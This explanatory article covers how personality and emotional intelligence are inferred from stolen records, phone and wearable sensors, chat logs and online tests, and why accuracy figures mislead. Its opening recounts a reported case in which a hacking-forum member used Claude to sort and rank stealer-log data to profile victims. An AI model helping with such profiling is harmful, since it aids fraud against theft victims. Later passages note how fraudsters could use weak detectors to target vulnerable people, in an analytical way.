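# Inferring personality and emotional intelligence from breached data, sensors and online tests

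## Personality, emotional intelligence and the records that may reveal them

Psychologists usually measure personality and emotional intelligence with questionnaires and tests, but researchers, companies and criminals also try to estimate such attributes from records of what people do. The AI company Anthropic (2025) described a case in which a member of a Russian-speaking hacking forum used its model Claude to process stealer logs, which are files of passwords, browsing records and system details that malware has taken from someone's computer. With Claude's help, the forum member sorted the websites into categories, counted the visits, and used the counts to rank each victim's interests and profile the victim's online behaviour.

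A ranked list of interests is not a measurement of personality. How much the two differ depends on how psychologists define and measure personality traits.

### Traits and states

A psychological trait is a pattern in how someone thinks, feels and behaves that lasts for years and holds across situations. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a chapter for psychology students, gives three conditions for a trait. People with the trait show it fairly consistently across situations, so someone talkative at home tends to be talkative at work. They also keep it over time, for example from age 30 to age 40. Finally, people have to differ on it, so walking on two feet is not a personality trait.

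A state, such as a bad mood this afternoon or a burst of sociability at a wedding, is the brief counterpart of a trait. John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, report that laypeople distinguish the two much as psychologists do. Laypeople see states as brief and externally caused and traits as lasting and internally caused, and they want to see a behaviour more often and in more settings before they call it a trait.

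Many psychologists now treat a trait as a distribution of states. An extravert isn't outgoing all day, but is outgoing more often than an introvert with the same opportunities, so a single moment is weak evidence of the trait. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* puts the correlation between one momentary report of extraversion and the trait score at about .21. A correlation (r) measures how closely two scores move together, on a scale from -1 to 1. Bauditz, Gander and colleagues (2026), in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, cite estimates that only 18 to 33 percent of the variation in momentary personality states lies between people. The rest is variation within each person from one hour to the next.

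In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel went further, suggesting from this kind of inconsistency that a broad trait such as honesty might exist mainly in the eye of the observer. Children who cheat on school tests, for example, may follow every rule in a game. The distribution view partly answers this objection, because a person's average behavior can be stable even when their behavior varies from moment to moment. It also means that anyone working from records needs a lot of them. Montag, Duke and Markowetz (2016), in *Toward Psychoinformatics*, give the example of a researcher who estimates the size of someone's vocabulary from one day of messages, all written to a small child.

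### The Big Five

The standard model of personality has five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its founders started from the dictionary because they assumed that language has a word for any difference between people that matters socially. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms for describing people, which Raymond Cattell cut to 35 variables. Later researchers had people rate themselves and others on such variables. Using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together, they repeatedly found five groups.

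Much of this work relied on Cattell's short list, so the five traits might have been a product of that selection. Lewis Goldberg tested this in 1990 with 1,710 adjectives and found the same five. He had also coined the name "Big Five", in which "Big" means that each trait is broad enough to cover many narrower characteristics.

The table describes the two ends of each trait. Some of the behaviours come from John and colleagues, who compared 375 undergraduates' trait scores with how often the students said they did various things. The others are Noba's examples.

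| Trait | High scorers tend to | Low scorers tend to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openness | learn things for the pleasure of it, watch documentaries, arrange their homes in unusual ways | keep to a few interests, avoid unfamiliar moral outlooks |
| Conscientiousness | arrive on time, study hard, check their work for mistakes | act on impulse, leave dirty dishes in the sink for days |
| Extraversion | introduce themselves to strangers at parties, take charge of organising a project | keep quiet when they disagree, choose a book over a loud party |
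| Agreeableness | comfort upset friends, lend their belongings, speak well of others | press their own rights quickly, be rude or uncooperative |
| Neuroticism | worry about small things, get upset when someone is angry with them | relax easily, ignore minor annoyances |

These are the ends of continuous scales, and most people score somewhere in the middle. "Introvert" and "extravert" are shorthand for lower and higher scores, not two kinds of person. Noba also describes the five scores as mostly independent, which slightly overstates their independence. *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* (Zadorozhny, Petrides and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations in pooled data of .43 between openness and extraversion, and -.43 between conscientiousness and neuroticism. Some psychologists prefer a rival model, HEXACO, which adds a sixth trait for honesty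 and humility.

The Big Five Inventory is a common questionnaire for measuring the five traits. Respondents rate 44 short statements about themselves from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the score for each trait is the average of its ratings. Extraversion has eight statements. Three of them describe the opposite of extraversion, such as "tends to be quiet", so the scorer reverses their ratings and a 2 counts as a 4. Among 829 people, John and colleagues found that scores on this inventory correlated with scores on two other questionnaires at .80 and .77, averaged over the five traits. After a correction for measurement error, both correlations were about .95.

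So the questionnaires largely agree about what they measure, which is one reason researchers use their results as ground truth, the score against which they check a prediction. But all three rely on self-description, so if someone misjudges themselves in the same way on each, the results will still agree.

### Two meanings of emotional intelligence

Emotional intelligence is a less settled idea, because psychologists use the name for two different things.

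Trait emotional intelligence is how well people say they perceive and handle emotions. A standard measure is the Trait Emotional Intelligence Questionnaire (TEIQue), a self-report form covering well-being, self-control, emotionality and sociability. Ability emotional intelligence is how well people solve emotional problems on a test with scored answers. The best-known test is the MSCEIT. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes its latest revision. Test-takers watch a short video and name the emotion on a face, put emotions in order of intensity, or read about a conflict and pick the reply most likely to produce a given emotional result.

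Both versions of the test score answers against expert judgment. In the original, a panel of experts answered each item separately, and test-takers earned credit in proportion to the share of experts who had chosen the same option. An option chosen by 81 percent of the experts earned 0.81 of a point. For the revision, eight psychologists judged the options using manuals of published emotion research, discussed their disagreements, and dropped items that had no clear answer.

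Ability tests and self-ratings of emotional intelligence agree weakly. Zadorozhny and colleagues give a pooled correlation of .26 after correcting for measurement error, so the two share about 7 percent of their variation. For one French ability test, *QEPro* reports correlations with self-rated emotional intelligence between -.07 and .06, which are close to zero. Part of the gap may arise because the instruments measure different things. *Self-Reported Levels of Personality Functioning from the Operationalized Psychodynamic Diagnosis (OPD) System* says that ability tests measure what people can do at their best, while trait questionnaires measure what they usually do. People may also misjudge themselves.

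The distinction matters for inference from records because only trait emotional intelligence is closely tied to the Big Five. In the same pooled data, it correlates at -.68 with neuroticism and .56 with extraversion, while ability emotional intelligence has no correlation above .20 with any of the five. A record that revealed someone's neuroticism would therefore be fairly useful for predicting how emotionally skilled they claim to be, but of very little use for predicting their MSCEIT score. Because of this overlap, some critics complain that trait emotional intelligence is mostly familiar personality traits under a new name and so has little use of its own. Andrei, Siegling and colleagues (2016) set out to examine that complaint.

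### Where the data come from

Someone who wants to know another person's traits without meeting them has three main sources.

Breached data consists of records that someone took from a system without permission. Leaked data is a broader term for records exposed or published without their subjects' consent, through theft or carelessness. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals are turning stolen data into a thriving black market* (2025) lists logins, card numbers, medical records and social media accounts among criminals' targets. After a theft, the thief, a broker and many buyers may hold the records, as well as the organisation that first collected them. According to Europol's *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), brokers take data from many people at once, using whatever tools suit the occasion, so a person's data can be stolen without anyone targeting them. Hardly any of this material was collected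 to measure personality, and it offers clues at most. The exception would be a stolen copy of a test company's database, which would already contain people's answers and scores.

Sensor streams come from phones and wearables, usually through passive sensing, in which the device collects data without the user having to do anything. *PEACH, a smartphone- and conversational agent-based coaching intervention for intentional personality change* notes that phone apps can access location, nearby Bluetooth devices, app use and call logs. In *Watch your Watch*, Zufferey, Humbert and colleagues (2023) obtained step counts, heart rate, sleep time, activities and battery level from Fitbit wristbands.

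A wristband typically sends its readings to an app on the owner's phone, which passes them to the maker's server. Users can also share the readings with other companies' apps, and Zufferey and colleagues cite a study in which 70 percent of tracker owners had shared data with at least one. Employers and insurers can offer free devices in exchange for the data. Governments might demand access, and thieves can break into the server or intercept the wireless link. All of these parties would hold clues to the wearer's traits, but no trait scores. Researchers who want scores have to collect them separately. In *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*, an app recorded two weeks of phone use and sensor data, and a questionnaire provided the Big Five scores.

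Of these sources, only online tests measure a trait directly, because people answer items that a psychologist wrote for that purpose or, on many websites, that someone wrote for entertainment. The site's operator holds the answers, as does anyone the operator shares them with. The answers can still be inaccurate. Montag and colleagues point out that people shade their answers towards what sounds acceptable and remember their own habits badly, such as how many hours they spend on their phones. Logs don't rely on memory, but someone still has to work out how they relate to a trait.

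### Why a trait might leave traces

The basic argument is that a trait is a tendency to do certain things often, and some of those things leave traces. The psychologist Sam Gosling shows rooms that were identical before their occupants moved in and that reflected the occupants' different personalities within weeks. In *A room with a cue* (2002), strangers who saw only a person's bedroom or office formed similar impressions of that person. These impressions partly matched ratings by the occupants and by people who knew them, more closely for some traits than for others.

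Personality may also show in digital records. An extravert who likes company may make more calls and spend time near more people's phones. Someone high in openness who watches documentaries and reads about unfamiliar subjects will have a varied browsing history. A conscientious person's alarm may go off at the same time every weekday.

This has limits even in principle. Gosling calls such marks "behavioral residue", and in Smithsonian's *How to Be a Snoop* he says that much of what people do, such as smiling or saying hello, leaves none. A mark also doesn't have to come from a trait, since the regular alarm might belong to a careless person with a strict employer.

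Bauditz and colleagues distinguish the situations people encounter from how people interpret them, and conclude that interpretation is the main driver of the link between situations and momentary personality states. In their example, two commuters sit in the same traffic jam, one fuming and the other happily listening to music. A location log would be the same for both. Heart rate might tell them apart, but sensors are much better at recording where people are than how they interpret their situation, and a trait like neuroticism is largely about interpretation.

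### Three questions that people run together

Even if a trait leaves traces in data, whether someone who has the data can use it to control people depends on three separate questions: whether anyone can infer the trait at all, whether the inference is accurate for a particular person, and whether it helps anyone manipulate that person.

To infer a trait, a model's predictions need only beat the baseline, the accuracy someone would reach by guessing without any data about the person. A model can do this across a few hundred people and still be wrong about a large share of them. In *Watch your Watch*, Zufferey and colleagues used four months of data from more than 200 volunteers to sort people into low, middle and high scorers on openness, extraversion and neuroticism. Their model did better than chance on these three traits, but they report that it was not highly accurate for any trait.

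How accurate these inferences need to be depends on who uses them. An advertiser with a million addresses may profit from guesses that are slightly better than chance, since the errors cost little. An employer who rejects an applicant because of such a guess could easily be wrong about that person.

Claims about manipulation need a different kind of evidence. The usual worry is psychological targeting, which means choosing or writing a message to fit a person's measured or inferred traits. Testing whether it works requires sending people matched and unmatched messages and comparing what they do. Zufferey and colleagues did not run such a test and had no reason to, but they state as fact in their introduction that knowing someone's personality lets others manipulate that person more efficiently. They cite Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy involved in the 2016 US presidential campaign.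 CREST, a British centre for security research, describes the same affair more cautiously. It says that data from about 87 million Facebook accounts were collected without explicit consent, and that data like these were "supposedly" used to target voters.

Manipulation doesn't necessarily require knowledge of the victim's personality traits. A fraudster who learns from a stealer log which bank a victim uses can write a convincing fake message from that bank without knowing how neurotic the victim is. The forum member in Anthropic's case was ranking interests and sorting websites. Those profiles could be useful for fraud even if they were useless as personality assessments.

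## How a trait is predicted and what an accuracy figure means

Phone logs contain no trait scores, so researchers start with people who have supplied both logs and questionnaire answers, and look for patterns that link the two. They then use those patterns to predict the traits of people who have supplied only logs. This method is called supervised machine learning. *Personality Research and Assessment in the Era of Machine Learning* (Stachl, Pargent and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial for psychologists, describes it as the dominant kind of machine learning in their field.

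### From records to a prediction

Researchers start by asking volunteers to install a logging app or hand over existing records, and to fill in a personality questionnaire, which supplies the ground truth.

Raw logs are lists of events with times attached, such as a call at 21:14 and a screen unlock at 21:20. Most models can't use such lists directly, so researchers turn them into features, which are numbers that summarise a person's behaviour. A simple feature is the average number of incoming calls per day. In *Phone-based metric as a predictor for basic personality traits*, Mønsted, Mollgaard and Mathiesen (2018) also calculated the entropy of each person's calls and texts, which is low for someone who mostly contacts a few people and high for someone who contacts many people about equally. For their wristband study, Zufferey and colleagues divided the week into 42 four-hour blocks and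 calculated the average and variation of steps and heart rate in each.

Making features involves many small decisions. Montag and colleagues ask, for example, whether time spent only listening to music counts as phone use, and what to do when someone turns on the screen but never unlocks it. Stachl and colleagues write in their tutorial that improving the features often helps more than trying another algorithm.

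Next, the researchers fit a model, which means using a computer to find the combination of features that best reproduces the volunteers' questionnaire scores. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they make more than three calls a day. Flexible models can capture more complicated patterns, but they can also fit chance patterns in the data, which is called overfitting. Stachl and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data that follow a known curve. A straight line was too simple and explained 50 percent of the variation in new data points. A moderately flexible curve explained 94 percent. A very flexible curve passed through every training point but explained only 79 percent of the variation in new points.

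Researchers test a model on people whose data were not used to fit it. In ten-fold cross-validation, they split the volunteers into ten groups, fit the model on nine, predict the scores of the tenth, and repeat this until each group has been the test group once. They compare the model's errors with those of a baseline, which usually predicts the average score of the training volunteers for everyone. Stachl and colleagues say that flexible models often do worse than this baseline when personality datasets are small.

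People apply the model to strangers only after that. They have the strangers' records but no questionnaire scores, so nobody can tell which predictions are wrong.

Someone can ask a large language model to rate a person on each trait from their writing, without first training it on people with known scores. Researchers call this zero-shot prediction, and *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) describes a test of it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Facebook posts. The ratings still need to be tested for accuracy. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), zero-shot estimates for several questionnaire items had almost no correlation with people's own answers.

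Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) used supervised learning instead of this shortcut in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* They collected ChatGPT logs from 668 people and trained a language model to predict the traits.

### One person and a crowd

Studies that predict a score usually report the correlation between predicted and measured scores. *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones* (Stachl, Au and colleagues, 2020) reports r = 0.37 for extraversion. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites the same figure as the average for a model trained on more than 3 million job-interview transcripts.

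To see what 0.37 means, suppose that predicted and measured scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Extraversion is scored on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. Without data about individuals, the best guess for everyone is 50, and the typical error is 10 points.

Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variance that the prediction explains, here 0.37² = 0.137, or about 14 percent. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the unexplained share, √(1 − 0.137) = 0.93, so it falls by only about 7 percent, from 10 points to 9.3.

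If someone's prediction is one standard deviation above the average prediction, the best estimate of their score is 53.7. But 95 percent of people with that prediction would score between about 35 and 72, a range that includes clear introverts and clear extraverts. The chance that a prediction correctly places a randomly chosen person above or below average is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

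Suppose someone picks the 100 people with the highest predictions out of 1,000. The top tenth of a normal distribution averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the measured scores of these 100 people average 0.37 × 1.75 = 0.65 standard deviations above the mean, or 56.5 points. About 25 of them are among the 100 most extraverted people in the group, compared with 10 in a random draw.

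So the same prediction can be poor for judging one person but useful for selecting from a crowd. An advertiser seeking strong extraverts reaches two and a half times as many with the same number of ads. But an employer who assumes that any one of the 100 is really in the top tenth will be wrong about three-quarters of the time.

A correlation mainly measures whether the model ranks people in the right order. If a model rates everyone 20 points too high, its correlation doesn't change. Stachl and colleagues note that this may not matter to a recruiter who only wants the best applicants. It does matter to someone who wants to know a person's actual score, and for that purpose a better measure is

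R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average).

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. The 14 and 7 percent above hold only if the predictions are on the right scale. I would worry more about this with zero-shot ratings, because nobody has fitted them to the questionnaire.

### The limit set by the questionnaire

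Some of the error comes from the questionnaire rather than the model. People misread items or answer differently on a bad day, so part of each score is noise that no record of behaviour could predict. A questionnaire's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. If the reliability is 0.80, even a perfect measure of the trait would correlate with the scores at only √0.80 ≈ 0.89.

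The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

Such corrections explain how the agreement between Big Five questionnaires could rise from about 0.8 to 0.95 in the comparison by John and colleagues. For a prediction from records, it makes sense to correct only for measurement error in the questionnaire. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.37 becomes 0.37 / √0.80 = 0.41, which estimates how closely the predictions follow the trait itself. Correcting for noise in the phone logs as well would produce a higher number, but that number would apply only to noise-free logs, which nobody has.

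The formula assumes that errors are random, but not all of them are. For example, some people habitually choose the extreme answers on any questionnaire. Stachl and colleagues warn that if such habits are related to the trait, a flexible model may predict the habits as well as the trait. The correction would then exaggerate how well the model predicts the trait. Anyone comparing two studies also has to check whether both corrected their figures. The 0.37 from the smartphone study is uncorrected.

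### Thirds, baselines and percentages

Many studies don't predict a score. The researchers rank the volunteers by questionnaire score, divide them into three equal groups, and have a model classify each person as low, middle or high. Random guessing is right a third of the time. Mønsted and colleagues report their accuracy as a relative improvement over a baseline:

improvement = (share correct with the model / share correct with the baseline) − 1.

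The best result in the wristband study by Zufferey and colleagues was for extraversion, where the model was right about 52 percent of the volunteers. This is a 58 percent improvement over the baseline of 33 percent. Someone who sees only the 58 percent figure could easily mistake it for the share of people the model got right.

Cögendez and colleagues similarly report that accuracy for extraversion was 44 percent better than the baseline when people had been chatting about relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline was random guessing among three equal classes, the model was right 48 percent of the time, not 44. Mønsted and colleagues instead use a baseline that always guesses the most common class, which is right more than a third of the time if the classes are unequal. Euronews' *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026) reported accuracy of up to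 61 percent in the ChatGPT study. If both figures describe the same result, its baseline was about 42 percent. For comparison, the r = 0.37 prediction would put about 44 percent of people in the right third, which is 33 percent better than random guessing.

Dividing people into classes also discards information. Classifying a low scorer as "high" counts as no worse an error than classifying them as "middle". Two people on either side of a cut-off may differ by a single questionnaire answer. This problem is worst with two classes, because the cut-off then falls in the middle of the bell curve, where most people score.

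Even so, using two classes tends to produce more impressive figures. *Personality Trait Inference Via Mobile Phone Sensors* (2024) reports F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.78 with two classes and 0.25 to 0.47 with more, on the same phone data. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how many members of a class the model finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class. Stachl and colleagues call classification a "debatable" way to boost reported performance, and ask researchers who use it to share their data so that others can calculate the errors in the original scores.

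### When the thing predicted is rare

Splitting people into equal thirds makes every class common. A particular weakness that someone wants to find may be much rarer, and in that case even a fairly accurate detector is wrong about most of the people it flags.

Suppose that 5 percent of people have some psychological vulnerability. A detector has 70 percent sensitivity, which means that it flags 70 percent of the people who have the vulnerability, and 70 percent specificity, which means that it clears 70 percent of those who don't. Among 1,000 people, 50 are vulnerable, and the detector flags 35 of them. It also flags 30 percent of the other 950, which is 285 people. In total it flags 320 people and is right about 35 of them, or 11 percent. In general,

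share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)),

where the base rate is the share of people who have the vulnerability. For half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 96 percent.

Overall accuracy does not reflect this problem. The detector classifies 70 percent of the 1,000 people correctly, but labelling everyone as not vulnerable would be correct for 95 percent of them and would miss all 50 vulnerable people.

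A fraudster who doesn't mind wasted messages might still use the detector, because the third of the crowd it flags would include 70 percent of the crowd's vulnerable people.

### Contaminated evaluation

All of these figures will be inflated if someone used the test data to choose the model's features or settings. This is called a contaminated evaluation, and it often happens by accident. For example, a researcher with hundreds of features might keep the ones that correlate best with extraversion across all the volunteers, and only then split the volunteers into training and test groups. The people in the test group have then already influenced which features the model uses.

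A feature can appear to predict a trait purely by chance. If 1,821 unrelated features were pure noise, the best of them would still correlate with extraversion at about .14 in a sample of 600 people. In a sample of 40, the best would reach about .5, and it would seem to work on the test group too, because the researcher picked it partly for working there.

Stachl and colleagues tried this with 1,821 real phone features. They picked the ten that correlated most strongly with extraversion in the complete dataset, then trained and scored a random forest on the same people, and got an R² of 0.16. When they instead repeated the selection within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training group, R² fell to 0.04. Part of the drop came from no longer scoring the model on its own training data. The second procedure, called nested cross-validation, is the trustworthy one because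 it treats every choice that depends on the data as part of the training.

Mønsted and colleagues concluded that contaminated feature selection in small samples probably explains the high accuracies in earlier phone-record studies. Nested testing doesn't remove every problem of this kind. A researcher who tries many algorithms and reports only the best one has still chosen it partly by luck. The same is true of someone who tries twenty prompts on a language model and reports only the most accurate, even though nobody trained the model on the volunteers' data.

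### Why a model may fail on new people

A clean test estimates accuracy for people like the volunteers, and the volunteers in these studies are unusual. In the smartphone study by Stachl and colleagues, they were 24 on average, and 91 percent had finished the more academic kind of secondary school. Mønsted and colleagues studied students at a single technical university. Accuracy may differ for other people, because a night-time call that suggests extraversion in a student may reflect shift work in a nurse.

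Some predictive patterns are based on very few people. Yoga was one of the most informative features for openness in the wristband study, but only eight volunteers recorded any. A model that relies on it could misjudge the openness of staff at a company that offers free yoga classes.

The link between behaviour and a trait can also change over time, which researchers call concept drift. For example, liking *Game of Thrones* on a social network probably revealed more about someone during the first season than it did once the show was widely popular. Stachl and colleagues compared three rounds of data collection in the same project. The correlation between extraversion and use of messaging apps was .24 in 2014–15 and .14 in both later rounds, the last of them in 2017–18. They caution that something other than time might explain the fall.

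Accuracy can also be good on average but poor for some groups. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* notes that a study in which AI rated personality from open-ended writing and speech did not test how results might differ by age, gender or race.

Researchers who suspect that a model is less accurate for a new population can give a questionnaire to a sample of that population and measure the errors again. Someone with a leaked database usually can't do this. The people in the database may differ from the original volunteers in age, country and habits, and their records may lack half the features the model needs. The model will still produce a score for each person, and nothing in the output will show that the scores are less accurate.

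## Online personality tests as measurements and as a way to collect data

An online questionnaire is a cheap way to measure the traits of a lot of people. If whoever runs it also holds records about the people who take it, such as their Facebook activity, they can use the scores and records to build a model that scores people who never took the test.

### Scoring a questionnaire

The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public collection of questionnaire statements that anyone may use, edit or put on a website without asking permission. Its 50-statement Big Five questionnaire has ten statements for each trait, mixed so that people are less likely to notice which ones belong together. One extraversion statement is about livening up parties and another is about not talking much. A conscientiousness statement is about doing chores promptly. People rate each statement from 1 (a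 very inaccurate description of them) to 5 (very accurate).

To score the IPIP, the scorer reverses answers to statements about the low end of a trait, as with the Big Five Inventory, so a 2 becomes a 4. Someone who answers 4 about parties and 2 about not talking much therefore gets 4 + 4 = 8 points for those two statements. The scorer then adds the ten answers instead of averaging them, which gives an extraversion score between 10 and 50.

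The questionnaire includes reversed statements because some people tend to agree with any statement. Someone who answers 4 to everything gets 5 × 4 + 5 × 2 = 30 for extraversion, the middle of the scale, because half of the extraversion statements are reversed. This only works if the two kinds of statement are balanced. The same questionnaire measures emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, with two ordinary statements and eight reversed ones. The person who answers 4 to everything gets 2 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 24 and looks slightly neurotic only because they tend to agree. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John fixed this in their revision of the Big Five Inventory by giving every trait equal numbers of both kinds.

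A total of 36 means little until someone compares it with other people's totals, and the result depends on who those people are. Gosling's *Ten Item Personality Measure (TIPI)* gives average scores for a very short test, based on visitors to a website about music and personality. A score above those averages is therefore high relative to that website's visitors, not necessarily to people in general.

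### Long and short forms

The revised Big Five Inventory has 60 statements, with shorter versions of 30 and 15. Gosling's test has ten, two per trait, and people rate each from 1 to 7. If someone feels slightly different one day and changes one answer by one point, their score on that trait moves by a twelfth of its possible range, compared with a fortieth on the 50-statement questionnaire.

The usual estimate of a questionnaire's reliability is its internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha), which depends on how many statements there are and how closely the answers to them correlate. For n statements with an average correlation of c,

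internal consistency = n × c / (1 + (n − 1) × c).

If c is 0.3, two statements give 0.46, three give 0.56 and twelve give 0.84.

Published figures follow the same pattern, though they come from different groups of people. *Validation of the Turkish Fear of War Scale (FOWARS)* cites earlier values of .79 to .89 for the 60-statement form and reports .71 to .78 for the 15-statement form in its own sample. *Who feels like they belong*, a study of college students, reports values for a ten-statement version of the older inventory that range from .22 for openness to .70 for extraversion.

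The value of .22 is very low partly because two statements have to cover a broad trait. Soto and John explain that statements about different sides of a trait overlap less, which lowers internal consistency even when the breadth is useful. A fairer test is whether people get the same score when they retake the questionnaire. The same students' scores at two points in time correlated at .53 to .69, depending on the trait.

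A reliability of .53 is low for judging one person. On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, it implies a typical measurement error of 10 × √(1 − 0.53) = 6.9 points, compared with 3.9 points for a reliability of .85. In *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, Soto recommends the full form for most studies and the shorter ones only when limited time or respondent fatigue rules it out.

### What the scores predict

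Personality trait scores predict some life outcomes. Soto (2019), in *How Replicable Are Links Between Personality Traits and Consequential Life Outcomes*, retested 78 published links between a trait and an outcome, with about 1,500 people in a typical test. He replicated 87 percent of them, typically at about 77 percent of the strength first reported. Beck and Jackson (2021), in *A Mega-Analysis of Personality Prediction*, pooled data on 171,395 people from ten long-running surveys and found that personality was robustly associated with later outcomes in health, work and social life.

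Personality traits are linked to life outcomes, but mostly weakly. For educational attainment, *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes* reports average correlations from .008 for agreeableness to .148 for openness. All five traits together reach .232, explaining about 5 percent of the variance. *Big Five personality traits and voting*, a review that pooled many studies, found that the traits' correlations with voting or intending to vote ranged from -.09 to .07. Even with everyone's exact questionnaire scores, a campaign would know very little about who was going to vote.

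The evidence is mixed on whether short tests predict much worse than long ones. In the voting review, the correlations remained statistically significant for short tests but not for long ones, possibly because the studies with the most participants tended to use short tests. *Childhood temperament and adulthood personality differentially predict life outcomes* found that Gosling's ten statements explained about as much of people's life outcomes as a longer test did. But *Are small measures big problems* (2022), which pooled business studies, found that several short-test results fell outside the range expected from earlier reviews of long tests.

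Random error in a test weakens its correlation with an outcome. The expected result is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If the true correlation between a trait and an outcome is .12, a test with a reliability of .85 will show about .11 and a test with a reliability of .55 will show about .09. Researchers would need tens of thousands of people to detect that difference dependably. So a short test can be nearly as good as a long one for studying large groups, even though its errors for each person are much larger. A short test is also quick enough that people will finish it for fun, which makes it easier to collect a million scores.

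### Types and traits

Many popular tests report a type instead of a score. The best known, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, sorts people into 16 types by giving them one of two letters on each of four scales, such as E for extravert or I for introvert. A type test therefore reports only which side of a cutoff someone falls on, while a Big Five test reports where they fall on each scale.

Most people score near the middle, so a small error can put them on the other side of the cutoff. If each of the four scales has a retest correlation of .80, which is respectable for a questionnaire, and scores follow a bell curve cut at the average, the chance of landing on the same side twice is 1/2 + arcsin(0.80)/π, or about 80 percent. If the scales are also independent, the chance of getting the same four letters twice is 0.80 to the fourth power, or about 40 percent. Most people would therefore get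 a different type the second time, even if their personality had not changed.

Types also make poor labels for training a model, because dividing people into classes discards information. But the operator of a type test still has the original answers and can calculate scores from them.

### Faking and self-flattery

Some people sincerely describe themselves too favorably, while others do it deliberately, which psychologists call faking. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* cites an estimate that 32 percent of job applicants in the United States exaggerate their good qualities.

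Weissenbacher, Jud and Krammer (2025), in *Testing personality in student selection*, measured how much scores change when something depends on them. People registering for an Austrian teacher-training admission exam took a Big Five questionnaire in a voluntary study that could not affect their result. They later answered the same statements again as part of the exam. Among the 448 people whose answers the researchers could match, average scores rose on all five traits (counting neuroticism as emotional stability). Emotional stability rose most, from 3.48 to 3.97 on a five-point scale, and agreeableness least, from 4.07 to 4.18.

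*Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments* notes that people exaggerate by different amounts, which changes who ranks highest. An employer or university therefore can't fix the ranking by subtracting the same amount from every score. Weissenbacher and colleagues tried to predict who would fake from age, gender, intelligence, personality and motivation, but these explained less than 7 percent of the differences in faking for any trait, so there is no good way to correct an individual's score. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories*, faking also bunches scores together and makes them less reliable.

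Some hiring tests are very easy to fake. McHire, a recruitment site used by most McDonald's franchisees, has a chatbot that gives applicants a personality test. The security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry took the test and described it in *Would you like an IDOR with that*. They had to say whether phrases, such as one about enjoying overtime, described them, and they found it simple to guess which answers an employer would want.

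Someone who takes a quiz out of curiosity has less reason to fake their answers than a job applicant does. They may still flatter themselves, but they have no job to win, and honest answers give them a more interesting result. The operator of an entertaining quiz may well get more accurate answers than an employer does.

### From test answers to a model

Users of the Facebook app myPersonality could take psychological tests and let the researchers behind the app use data from their Facebook profiles. For each user who did both, the researchers had a questionnaire score and a record of behaviour.

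Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied the Facebook Likes of 58,466 of the app's American users. People clicked Like to endorse pages about bands, brands, films and so on, and Facebook showed these Likes publicly by default at the time.

They began with a table that had one row per person and one column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 where the person had clicked and a 0 elsewhere. They then used singular-value decomposition to reduce each row to 100 numbers, each summarising a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together. They fitted a linear model to predict trait scores from these numbers and tested it with ten-fold cross-validation.

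The predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at .43 for openness, .40 for extraversion, and no more than .30 for the other three traits. By the arithmetic in the previous section, a correlation of .43 explains 18 percent of the variance and places about 64 percent of people on the correct side of the average. A single Like provided some information, and each further Like added less than the one before.

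The paper's most striking claim about personality is that Likes are roughly as informative about openness as the test score itself. The claim compares the correlation between predictions and test scores, .43, with the test's own retest correlation, which was only .50. The test had just 20 statements for all five traits. If .50 is its reliability, its scores correlate with the underlying trait at √0.50 = .71, and the predictions correlate with the trait at about .43 / .71 = .61. Likes therefore came fairly close to a short, noisy test, but fell far short of a questionnaire with a reliability of .85, which would correlate with the trait at .92.

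The study's figures for other attributes are higher and easier to misread. Kosinski and colleagues report that the model correctly distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of men, one from each group, and the model is right if it gives the gay man the higher score, so the figure does not mean that the model was right about 88 percent of men. Only 4.3 percent of men in the sample counted as gay. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the cut-off is halfway between their peaks, about 15 percent of the men whom the model labels gay would be gay.

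Even so, the study showed that people reveal things they don't mean to. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied mostly on less obvious Likes, such as those for pop singers and television series. Liking curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Users can't hide the revealing Likes if they don't know which ones they are.

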